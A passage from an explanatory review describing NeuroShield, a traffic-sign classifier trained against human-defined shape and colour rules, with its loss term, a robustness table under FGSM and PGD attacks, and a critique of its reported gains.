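In all these methods, an algorithm finds the codes and people try to interpret them afterwards. *NeuroShield* (Shafiee Sarvestani, Schmidt and Roohi, 2026) instead starts with attributes that people defined in advance, which are the expected shape, colours and icon of each of 43 German traffic signs. A stop sign, for instance, must be red and octagonal. The network, a modified ResNet18, predicts both the sign and these attributes from the same 512 features.

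Training penalises the network when it is more confident about a sign than about the sign's attributes. The penalty is −ln T, with

T = min( 1, Π_j p_j^(w_j) / p_class ),

where p_class is the confidence in the sign, p_j the confidence in attribute j and w_j its weight. If the network is 90% sure of "stop sign" and 90% sure of "octagon" but only 50% sure of "red", and both weights are 1, T is 0.45/0.9 = 0.5 and the penalty is 0.69.

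The symbols have clear names from the start, so nobody has to guess what a numbered symbol means. However, someone has to write the rules, which is easy for traffic signs and much harder for 1,000 kinds of animals and objects. The network also predicts the label alongside the attributes, not from them, so an explanation such as "red and octagonal" may agree with the label without having produced it.

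| Training on traffic signs | Unaltered signs | PGD at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.7% | 25.5% |
| Rules only | 97.9% | 19.9% |
| FGSM-attacked images | 96.5% | 35.0% |
| FGSM-attacked images and rules | 98.2% | 42.7% |
| PGD-attacked images | 4.5% | 38.7% |
| PGD-attacked images and rules | 98.5% | 56.0% |

Rules alone made the network easier to attack. Shafiee Sarvestani and colleagues emphasise the gain of 17 points from adding rules to training on PGD-attacked images, but the baseline network in that comparison had failed, recognising only 4.5% of unaltered signs. Its reported robust accuracy of 38.7% is impossible, because an attacker can leave an image unchanged, so robust accuracy can't exceed accuracy on unaltered images. The comparison with FGSM training is more believable and gives a gain of about eight points. They tested only FGSM and PGD attacks, and given the failure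 of Mustafa and colleagues' defence, even this gain needs confirming with stronger attacks.
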